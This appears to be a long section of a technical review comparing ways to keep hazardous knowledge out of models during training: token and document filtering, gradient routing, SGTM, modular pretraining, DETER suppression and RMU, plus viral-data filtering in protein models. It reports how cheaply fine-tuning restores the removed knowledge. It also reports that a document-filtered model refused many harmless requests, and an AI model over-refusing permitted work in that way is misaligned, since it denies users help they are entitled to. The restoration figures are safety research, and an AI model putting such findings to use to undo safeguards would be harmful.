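Running the classifier takes at most about 0.9 billion operations per token, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so filtering adds roughly 8% to the computation for a model with 1.8 billion parameters and less than 0.2% for one with 100 billion. These figures leave out training the classifier.

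### Masking and removal

If an article about bats included the sentence "Some bats carry rabies, a fatal infection of the brain, and roost in the same caves each winter," a token filter might flag the seven words from "rabies" to "brain". Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never reads them.

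| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filtering, if the classifier flags the article | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | The 11 words about bats and caves |
| Token removal | The 11 words, with placeholders in the gap | The 11 words |

Both token methods change the training loss in the same way:

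loss = − sum over tokens of k_t × log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here k_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The methods differ in what "the tokens before it" contains. Under masking, "rabies" stays in the context while the model learns to predict "roost", so the model can still learn some associations between medical words and the text around them, which removal prevents.

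A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article about bats, and many web pages also mix medical text with other text. According to the classifier, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a small amount of medical text, which a document filter would mostly let through. The document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If flagged documents are of average length, removing them discards non-medical text equal to about 9% of the corpus and still leaves medical passages throughout the rest.

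The document classifier did at least as well at its own task as the token classifier, with an F1 score of 0.94. The advantage of token filtering therefore probably comes from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, not from better classification.

### How much medical knowledge the filters removed

Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same medical loss, models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss than models trained with document filtering. This confirms the prediction that a finer filter does less damage to adjacent knowledge without letting more of the target through. EleutherAI's comparison of thresholds had left that question open.

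The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. If training text increases in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the equivalent unfiltered models would have about 22 million parameters for token removal and 330 million for document filtering.

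At the exponent of 0.05 used in earlier examples, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss about 19% higher. Both differences are large, though 7,000 sounds more extreme than a 56% increase. The slowdown grew with model size because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly as compute increased.

Rathi and Radford also gave the models multiple-choice exams after fine-tuning them on 122,000 questions so they could handle the format. Filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical subjects in MMLU.

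The largest difference appeared in open-ended answers. The researchers asked chat-trained models health questions like those people type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of up to 20 and the rates of relevant and coherent answers by a factor of about three. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria, while the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both token-filtered models took "cold" to mean low temperature.

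A model without hazardous knowledge may therefore give fluent, false answers instead of admitting ignorance. Such answers matter little if the user wanted a weapon, but they could mislead a patient or student who asks an ordinary question about the removed subject. An exam score near chance would not show how misleading the answers are.

Token removal was also the hardest method to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 13 times as much after token removal. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps. Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and the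 decline was steepest for RMU.

### The cost in biology and other subjects

On multiple-choice questions, token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on the other sciences or the humanities. Document filtering did about as well on these retained subjects. A small change in biology is hard to measure because MMLU has so few biology questions that a score of 40% has a sampling error of between four and five points either way.

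On a test of about 3,000 everyday instructions outside medicine with open answers, all the models scored broadly the same, with a very slight decline after filtering. However, the test used only one training run per model, and the models were too small to do much demanding work that filtering could have damaged.

Rathi and Radford show the effect on biology loss in graphs, as curves for models of increasing size. Glarou and Jaggi, who repeated both kinds of filtering in the same medical set-up, give figures for the loss on the correct answers to MMLU's biology questions:

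| Parameters | Rise in biology loss, document filtering (nats) | Rise in biology loss, token filtering (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.44 | 1.01 |

A rise of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives each token of the right answer about two-thirds of the probability it otherwise would. A rise of 0.7 nats halves the probability. These drops matter, but a model can still rank the right answer above the wrong ones despite them.

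The figures do not grow steadily with scale. The highest figure comes from the largest model, but at that size Glarou and Jaggi also raised the share of tokens they filtered from 15% to 20%. Their document filter removed 20% of tokens at every model size, and its effect on biology stayed roughly constant. Even if the gap in loss were constant, the gap in compute would grow with scale.

Token filtering affected biology more here because it also removed about twice as much medical ability, measured in nats. Under both methods, biology loss rose by roughly a quarter to a third as much as medical loss. We can't tell from this which filter is more selective, since they removed different amounts of medical ability, but there is no sign of a large advantage for token filtering.

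The evidence on distant subjects is more consistent. Roland and colleagues, for example, found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on removed subjects but stayed small on retained ones.

### Classifier errors

To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the classifier's labels before filtering. If a classifier is right with probability a and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is:

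error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The classifier agreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels 89% of the time, so its error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the error rate was high. The largest model in this experiment had 521 million parameters.

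Random flipping is probably a harsher test than a real classifier's mistakes in one respect. It affects obvious cases as often as doubtful ones, so plainly medical text gets back into the corpus. But it understates the damage to the adjacent domain, because it spreads wrongly removed text evenly across all subjects instead of concentrating it near the boundary.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which catches more of the target but also removes more harmless text. Suppose that 10% of tokens are medical. A filter that removes half of all tokens, including every medical one, also removes 44% of the harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work with enough extra training compute, because the filter takes out nearly all of the medical text but leaves much of the rest, and a large model can learn the retained subjects from what remains. However,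 the more aggressive filters reduced performance on all subjects at the sizes they tested.

Exact labels for each token were less important. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of its surrounding passage. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the gap grew somewhat with scale. They also trained a strong classifier on labels produced by a weak one with 13 million parameters. The strong classifier did better than the weak one at the token level but worse at the document level. Token filtering may therefore be practical for a hazard that nobody has labelled in detail.

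Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford point out that if most of the benefit comes from filtering early, a developer could add the removed material back later in training and offer the resulting model to approved customers, without training a second model from scratch. The same step would be harder for an attacker with less compute.

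### Learning to refuse

Developers usually want a model to decline hazardous questions even if it could not answer them well. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmless text complied with harmful requests slightly more often than one trained on everything, which gave reason to expect that filtering might make refusal harder to teach.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured refusals on new questions of both kinds.

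| Model | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

Only one form of token filtering improved on the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did not learn which requests to refuse and turned down many harmless ones. This problem would affect every user, and exam scores do not measure it. It depended partly on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model seldom refused ordinary requests.

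Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to distinguish the kinds of text it was trained on from the kinds it was not. This would explain why removal worked best. Removal leaves almost no medical words in the training data, so a medical question is unfamiliar to the model, whereas document filtering leaves the same words in many pages that pass the filter. It would also explain the contrast with Maini and colleagues' results, because abusive or harmful requests consist mostly of ordinary words, so a model cannot recognise them by their unfamiliarity.

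If the explanation is right, token-filtered models can only learn to refuse broad categories of questions. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their smallest models to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The classifiers did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, though they could still distinguish medical from non-medical text. A developer who had filtered out all virology would probably struggle to teach the model to refuse questions about enhancing a pathogen while answering questions about vaccines.

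### From medicine to narrow hazards

Medicine takes up far more of the web than the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Removing it had little effect on distant subjects, which is good evidence that a much narrower filter would leave general ability almost intact. It is weaker evidence that the filter would spare neighbouring subjects. For example, hazardous virology might make up 0.1% of a corpus, and all other virology and microbiology 1%. A cautious filter that removed 1% of the text would hardly affect the corpus as a whole, but if its mistakes all fell on the neighbouring subjects, it would remove about nine-tenths of them. With a target as broad as medicine, a filter could not remove that large a share of the neighbouring subjects without discarding a conspicuous share of the corpus.

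Token filtering also works best when individual words identify the subject, as "rabies" and "catheter" do in almost any sentence. A protocol for altering a virus may consist largely of routine laboratory steps that appear in thousands of harmless papers, and the danger comes from combining them. Flagging those steps wherever they occur would damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, while flagging only the name of the virus would leave the method in the training data. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that improves medical ability, and they consider filtering hard to get right for dual-use information.

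The trend with scale is encouraging up to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a hazardous subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool supplies. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Labelling would also be harder for larger models. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged features and documents for their experiments, knows far more medicine than the models they trained, but developers of frontier models have no such superior annotator.

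Results from filtering medical text are a particularly poor guide to filtering cybersecurity text. The medical exams mostly test factual knowledge, and a sentence about bats still makes sense without the words on rabies. Code often stops making sense when a few tokens are missing, so a token filter that removed exploit techniques from code could also damage the examples from which a model learns to program.

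## Experiments that isolate or suppress knowledge during training

Localisation and a newer approach, suppression, are applied during training, whereas filtering is applied before it and unlearning after it. Suppression trains the model on a filtered corpus and, at intervals, also trains it to get worse at predicting some of the removed text.

### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

Each training passage produces a gradient, which specifies the direction and size of the change to each parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying this gradient by a mask that depends on the passage, so that chosen text changes only chosen parts of the network. They added spare units to a small model trained on children's stories, directed what it learned about forests and trees into those units, and then deleted the units. The deletion also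 disrupted the rest of the model, so they repaired it with a few steps of training on other stories.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted what a model learned from the word "California" to one dimension of its internal activity in most of its layers. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words there. They call this effect absorption. Absorption makes localisation attractive for hazards that are hard to label, because knowledge from unlabelled text tends to collect in the same place as knowledge from labelled text. It could also increase the loss of adjacent knowledge, since deleting "California" would presumably damage what the model knows about Oregon.

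Shilov and colleagues developed the idea into selective gradient masking (SGTM), the method they used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one attention head and 64 hidden units in every layer, then sorted the articles into three groups:

| Articles | Reserved parameters while the model reads | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Only the reserved ones |
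| A random tenth of the others | Set to zero | Only the unreserved ones |
| The remaining nine-tenths | On | All |

If g is the gradient, split into a reserved and an unreserved part, the update for each group uses:

- biology: (g_reserved, 0)
- the random tenth: (0, g_unreserved)
- everything else: (g_reserved, g_unreserved)

The random tenth prepares the network for the final step, in which the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The articles in the largest group don't need confident labels, because if one contains some biology, absorption should send much of what the model learns from it to the reserved parameters.

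The older version of gradient routing blocks the gradient inside the network, which also distorts the signal that reaches earlier layers. SGTM first calculates the whole gradient, then sets part of it to zero. The difference is large in practice. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the older version ended with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through training.

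### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the three other subjects most likely to contain some biology. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

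| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry, environment (adjacent) | Culture, geography, history (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper also reports a 6% general penalty for SGTM. Both filters improved general knowledge because the number of training steps was fixed. So compared with the weak filter, SGTM lost about 14% of its effective compute on general knowledge. These figures are probably uncertain by a few points. The weak filter removed only 3.7% of the text, and it is not obvious why replacing that share with text on other subjects should help as much as 10% more compute.

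SGTM did much less damage to adjacent subjects than the strict filter, but much more than the weak one. Going from the weak filter to SGTM increased the slowdown in biology from 20-fold to 100-fold, and in adjacent subjects from about 1.1-fold to 1.6-fold. Whether the extra suppression justifies the extra damage depends on how much the remaining knowledge of biology matters, since a 20-fold slowdown may be plenty for a school subject but too little for a weapon.

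Shilov and colleagues compare models throughout training, and on that basis they argue that SGTM has the better trade-off. If the weakly filtered model stops training early, when it predicts adjacent articles only as well as the finished SGTM model, it already predicts biology better than the SGTM model does. Poor training alone therefore doesn't explain SGTM's forgetting. But a developer would normally choose between finished models, and the finished weakly filtered model retains far more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The researchers found similar trade-offs when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology.

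The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology text to match the unfiltered model on biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. SGTM is therefore about as hard to undo with fine-tuning as filtering is, at least for a model of this size.

### Unlabelled examples

The case for localisation is strongest when labels are poor. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled so that they could control the labelling errors exactly.

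When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the trend continued, labelling errors would cause less leakage in larger models.

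But the SGTM model learned English less efficiently than the filtered model. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the finished SGTM model predicted English about as well as the filtered model had after 80% of its training. When all the Spanish was labelled, SGTM had no advantage over filtering. Spanish is also easy to isolate because it shares few words with English. Hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, so SGTM may not isolate unlabelled examples as well.

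### Modular pretraining

Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own module, a small feed-forward network that runs alongside the main one in every layer:

layer output = core(h) + sum over subjects of m_i × module_i(h)

Here h is the layer's input, and m_i is 1 if the developer has switched on the module for subject i and 0 otherwise. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The text always updates the module, but it updates the shared parameters only some of the time, with a probability the researchers choose. When the model trains on ordinary text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the core works about equally well with or without one.

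The first of these probabilities directly controls the trade-off between removal and cost. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and measured the compute ratio, where 1 means no loss of efficiency:

| Chance that the shared parameters learn from sensitive text | Core subjects | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Complete isolation removed more of the sensitive knowledge, but it also reduced the core's training efficiency by a tenth. The shared parameters evidently learn something generally useful from sensitive text, and keeping that benefit means letting them learn some of the sensitive subject too. The researchers chose 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for real data.

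The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language chosen to stand in for a company's private code. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training text. The rest was educational web pages, other code and general scientific papers. With its modules off, the model did nearly as well on this core text as a model trained on everything, and about as badly on the removed subjects as models that had never seen them. With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98.

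In a separate test with labels for only half the text, the modular model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its ratio on core text was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. Oddly, a model filtered with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on core text in the same test, whereas filtered models averaged 0.99 in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that the unlabelled sensitive text helped with other subjects. Differences of a few points in general performance seem to depend on the set-up as much as on the method.

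The experiments covered seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the widest range in any of these studies. At every size, the modular models performed much like the filtered ones on core text. The one anomaly was that the 5-billion-parameter model learned virology better than intended with the module on. Roland and colleagues trace this to a correction in how they combined gradients. They had trained the smaller models on the sensitive text three or four times to make up for the earlier procedure, and they kept that repetition for the largest model even though the correction had made it unnecessary. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

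None of these results measures damage to related fields. The core score averages over web text, code and papers, so it would hardly move if switching off virology had damaged cell biology or immunology. In a sample sentence about a herpes virus, the model without its virology module was much worse at predicting "latency", "viral" and "expression", but no worse at predicting ordinary words. "Expression" is a standard term throughout genetics. One sentence chosen as an illustration proves little, but it suggests looking for damage in the terms virology shares with other fields.

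### One model with the knowledge and one without

Localisation produces both a reduced model and a full model for approved users, but those users benefit only if the full model is good at the sensitive subject.

In its standard form, SGTM failed this test. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. Training had confined what it learned from labelled biology articles to one attention head and 64 hidden units per layer. Shilov and colleagues then reserved 256 units instead and let biology articles change some of the shared parameters too. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, with almost no loss in other subjects. However, the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%, so the removal was less thorough than before and weaker than the weak filter achieved.

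Modular pretraining produced five useful versions in one run (the core alone, and the core with each of the four modules), while filtering needed five runs. The developer can also switch on several modules together, which gives 16 combinations, and performance on virology did not drop when the other three modules were on. An alternative that added a small set of adapter parameters for each subject after the main training did about as well with one subject at a time, but got worse when the researchers combined the adapters.

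### Removing single documents

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) applies localisation on a much finer scale. Its one-billion-parameter model treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Every layer has 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 units in the pool are active while the model reads that article. The model tends to store a fact in an article's units if only that article contains it, and in the shared units if many articles repeat it. To remove an article, the developer stops using its units.

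This caused no measurable loss of general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four tests of science questions and common sense, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size, with a margin of error of 1.3 points. One of the four tests has two options per question, and both models scored only 51–53% on it, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a loss would hardly have shown up there.

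In this experiment, Ghosal and colleagues could remove knowledge without damaging related knowledge. When they switched off an article's units, the model lost most facts found only in that article but kept those it shared with other articles. Gradient ascent and NPO, applied to a finished model, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the targeted ones.

But the method does not remove knowledge that appears in several sources, and a hazardous technique may well appear in dozens of papers. To remove it, a developer would have to group all of those papers as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues similarly grouped the seven Harry Potter books, and removed them about as thoroughly as if the model had never been trained on them. They did not test whether this reduced the model's knowledge of other fantasy novels.

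### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi add suppression to the document filtering in their medical experiments. The model trains normally on the filtered corpus, except that after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical part of the removed text. In simplified form, with η as the learning rate:

- ordinary step: parameters ← parameters − η × gradient of the loss on retained text
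- suppression step: parameters ← parameters + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

The constant c, which sets the strength of the suppression, was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Gradient ascent is known to severely damage general ability when applied to finished models, but here 50 ordinary training steps follow each suppression step and can repair the damage.

The experiment is unusually useful for comparing effects on capability because it runs the same tests on four methods at four model sizes. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on target text, was applied to the document-filtered model and used as much medical text as the suppression steps did. The table shows results for models with 1,030 million parameters. The first two columns show how much the loss on correct exam answers rose, in nats, compared with an unfiltered model.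 The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring the model's loss on medical papers back to the unfiltered level.

| Method | Biology (adjacent) | Medicine (target) | Biology ÷ medicine | Tokens to recover (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| RMU after document filtering | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
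| DETER (suppression with document filtering) | 0.59 | 4.09 | 0.14 | 2.09 |

The third column divides the increase in loss on biology, the adjacent subject, by the increase in loss on medicine, the removed subject. For DETER, this ratio was about one seventh, less than half the ratio for either filter. The DETER model gave each token of a correct medical answer about a sixtieth of the probability that the unfiltered model did, and each token of a correct biology answer a little over half.

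Document filtering harms other capabilities partly because it removes documents by mistake. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to miss almost nothing, and in tests it caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. DETER makes the same mistakes because it uses the same filter. Its suppression steps alone added only 0.15 nats in biology and 2.82 in medicine, a ratio of 0.05. RMU, applied to the same filtered model, has a ratio of 0.20 when calculated the same way.

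DETER also had the lowest ratio at the smaller sizes, where its advantage was less pronounced:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 224 million | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 521 million | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1,030 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The ratio for DETER fell steadily with size, while the ratios for the two filters showed no clear trend. This is encouraging, but each figure comes from a single pretraining run and a biology test of 454 questions. The settings also changed at the largest size, so the last row is not fully comparable with the others.

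### Why RMU's ratio is flattering

RMU appears to damage biology less per unit of removal than either filter, but most of the loss of medical knowledge it adds is easy to reverse. At 1,030 million parameters, undoing RMU took 50,000 more tokens than undoing document filtering alone, or perhaps the text of ten research papers.

Results for the 521-million-parameter models show the effect on the exam answers. The "after" column gives the rise in medical loss that remained after fine-tuning returned a model's loss on medical papers to the unfiltered level.

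| Method | Biology before | Medicine before | Medicine after | Biology before ÷ medicine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.42 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.73 | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.31 |
| RMU | 1.12 | 5.35 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| DETER | 0.80 | 5.33 | 2.32 | 0.34 |

Fine-tuning undid nearly everything that RMU had added to the filter. Legitimate users of the model without fine-tuning would still experience the full loss in biology capability, so the last column compares that loss with the hazardous knowledge an attacker fails to recover. By that measure, RMU is easily the worst of the four, and DETER no longer has an advantage over the filters.

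This second ratio makes DETER look somewhat worse than it should, because reaching the "after" point took 1.58 million tokens for DETER and less than 0.2 million for each of the others. Even so, none of these token counts would stop a determined attacker. The 2.09 million tokens needed for the largest DETER model are equivalent to a few hundred papers, or 0.01% of its pretraining text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens, DETER still did worse on medical questions than document filtering, but no worse than token filtering.

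### Comparing removals of different depth

A ratio is probably not a fair comparison, because it seems unlikely that each nat of medical loss comes with the same loss of biology knowledge. The methods also stopped at very different levels of medical loss, from 1.27 nats for document filtering to 4.69 for RMU, and nobody has run them all to the same level.

The last few nats may do little harm to biology knowledge because they remove little that anyone could use. Once a model gives the right answer a fiftieth of its former probability, cutting that to a hundredth adds 0.7 nats to the loss and makes almost no practical difference. Gradient ascent can even make a model less likely to produce the right words than if it guessed at random. This probably happened with DETER at 521 million parameters, where the loss on medical papers rose by 11.1 nats. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 possible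 tokens would have a total loss of only 11.5 nats. Those extra nats enlarge the denominator of the ratio and make the harm to biology knowledge look smaller.

The results also depend on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on running text, their smallest models showed the reverse of the exam result. They wanted to keep biology and remove medicine, but the loss on biology preprints rose 1.29 times as much as the loss on medical papers after document filtering, and 1.11 times as much under DETER. DETER still did better than filtering alone, so the ranking of the two methods seems more reliable than either ratio.

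A developer who checks only general loss can miss damage to adjacent knowledge entirely. An optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, keeps a running record of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used one record for both in a 113-million-parameter model, general loss changed by only 0.01 nats, but the rise in loss on biology preprints went from 0.57 to 25.6. Sharing the record did not make the model any harder to retrain on medicine.

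### Whether the cost disappears or moves

Every experiment that tested a whole adjacent domain, including those with the best results, found that performance there fell. The finished SGTM model would need roughly 1.6 times as much training to match an unfiltered model on medicine, chemistry and the environment, assuming its loss falls with compute in the usual way. The extra training might also bring back some biology knowledge. DETER's biology loss was fairly close to that of the filter it builds on, but not lower.

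What these methods do achieve is more removal for a given adjacent cost, or at least more resistance to labelling errors. The developer pays for this in other ways:

| Method | Extra computation or memory | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5–6% of effective compute on general knowledge | Different training rules for three classes of text |
| Modular pretraining | Same training compute; four modules add 40% to the feed-forward parameters | Labels by subject; modules to switch for each user |
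| DETER | About 2% more compute; 33–50% more training memory | A second optimiser record; suppression strength and timing to tune |

The computation is manageable by the standards of a large training run, but the complexity may be a bigger obstacle. Roland and colleagues expect that putting their method into production would take significant effort, which frontier developers may prefer to avoid. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale.

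The loss of adjacent capabilities caused by bad labels and imprecise updates is therefore avoidable, but the loss caused by dual use remains. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. For those, a removable module only changes who loses the adjacent capabilities.

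## Biological models trained without viral data

When a text filter reduces a model's ability in biology, it may be because the filter removed harmless documents by mistake, or because other areas of biology depend on the hazardous material. These causes are easier to separate in models trained on biological sequences, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. Developers can remove viral proteins by source, without a classifier that might misjudge them. Experiments with such models have found almost no loss outside virology, but the loss within virology also affects people who develop vaccines and gene therapies.

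### Protein and genome language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Evolution tends to eliminate changes that break a protein, so a model that predicts well has learned which changes a protein tolerates and something about how it folds. Genome language models train on DNA instead. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one of them, Evo 2, learns to predict the next DNA letter much as a text model learns to predict the next word.

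A model that can predict which mutations a viral protein will tolerate could help a vaccine designer prepare for new strains or help an attacker design one. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so they can't rely on refusing requests or monitoring users. Several have therefore removed viral sequences from the training data.

### Training ESM-2 with and without viruses

The most thorough measurement is in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published with the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered versions learned from about 49.5 million sequences. For the others, the researchers used one of four nested filters, each removing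 everything that the narrower ones did:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and others) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close relatives among other proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained models with only the two widest filters.

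The widest filter removed any protein at least 30% identical to a viral one over most of its length. Only 18% of the sequences it removed were viral, so, like an imprecise text filter, it also discarded a lot of similar but non-viral material.

Maiwald and colleagues gave every model three tests. To test language modelling, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured the model's loss on the correct one. A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a loss of 3.0 nats. In a similar check at the end of training, the unfiltered 650-million-parameter model had a loss of 1.97 on non-viral proteins and 2.19 on viral ones.

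The test of mutation effects relied on laboratory experiments in which biologists had altered a protein in many ways and measured how well each variant worked. The model scores a change at one position, with that position hidden, as

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the new one 2%, the score is −3.0, which predicts that the change is harmful. The researchers compared the order of the model's scores with the order of the laboratory results in 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

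Contact prediction tests what a model has learned about a protein's shape. Two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up next to each other once the protein folds. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to predict which pairs are in contact. For each protein, they selected the pairs it rated most likely, taking as many pairs as the protein has amino acids, and measured the share that were in contact. The test used 1,403 viral proteins and 1,403 non-viral proteins of similar length.

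### Losses on viral and non-viral proteins

Removing all viruses from the training data had very little effect on the language modelling of other proteins. Non-viral loss changed by at most 0.008 nats at any size. The change was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02 nats, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. The rank correlation for non-viral mutations changed by less than 0.009 at every size.

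On viral proteins, the same filter did more damage as the models grew:

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Change in viral mutation correlation | Change in viral contact precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
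| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model typically assigned the correct viral amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model. For a viral protein of 200 amino acids, the drop in contact precision means five or six fewer correct pairs out of 200. The changes in mutation correlation at the three smallest model sizes could be due to chance.

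The damage grew because the unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they got larger. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it. For non-viral mutations, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. The filtered models kept nearly all the benefit of scale on the retained proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they filtered medical text. The gap on viral proteins was still widening when Maiwald and colleagues stopped training at 150,000 steps. The original ESM-2 was trained for 500,000.

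Contact prediction on non-viral proteins improved slightly, by 0.73 points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion. Filtering probably did not cause this improvement. Across the four filters at 650 million parameters, the change ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to the gain of 0.73. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so differences of this size could come from chance in training.

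Further training restored the lost performance cheaply at every size, which limits both the protection that filtering gives and the lasting cost to virologists.

### Retroviruses account for most of the damage

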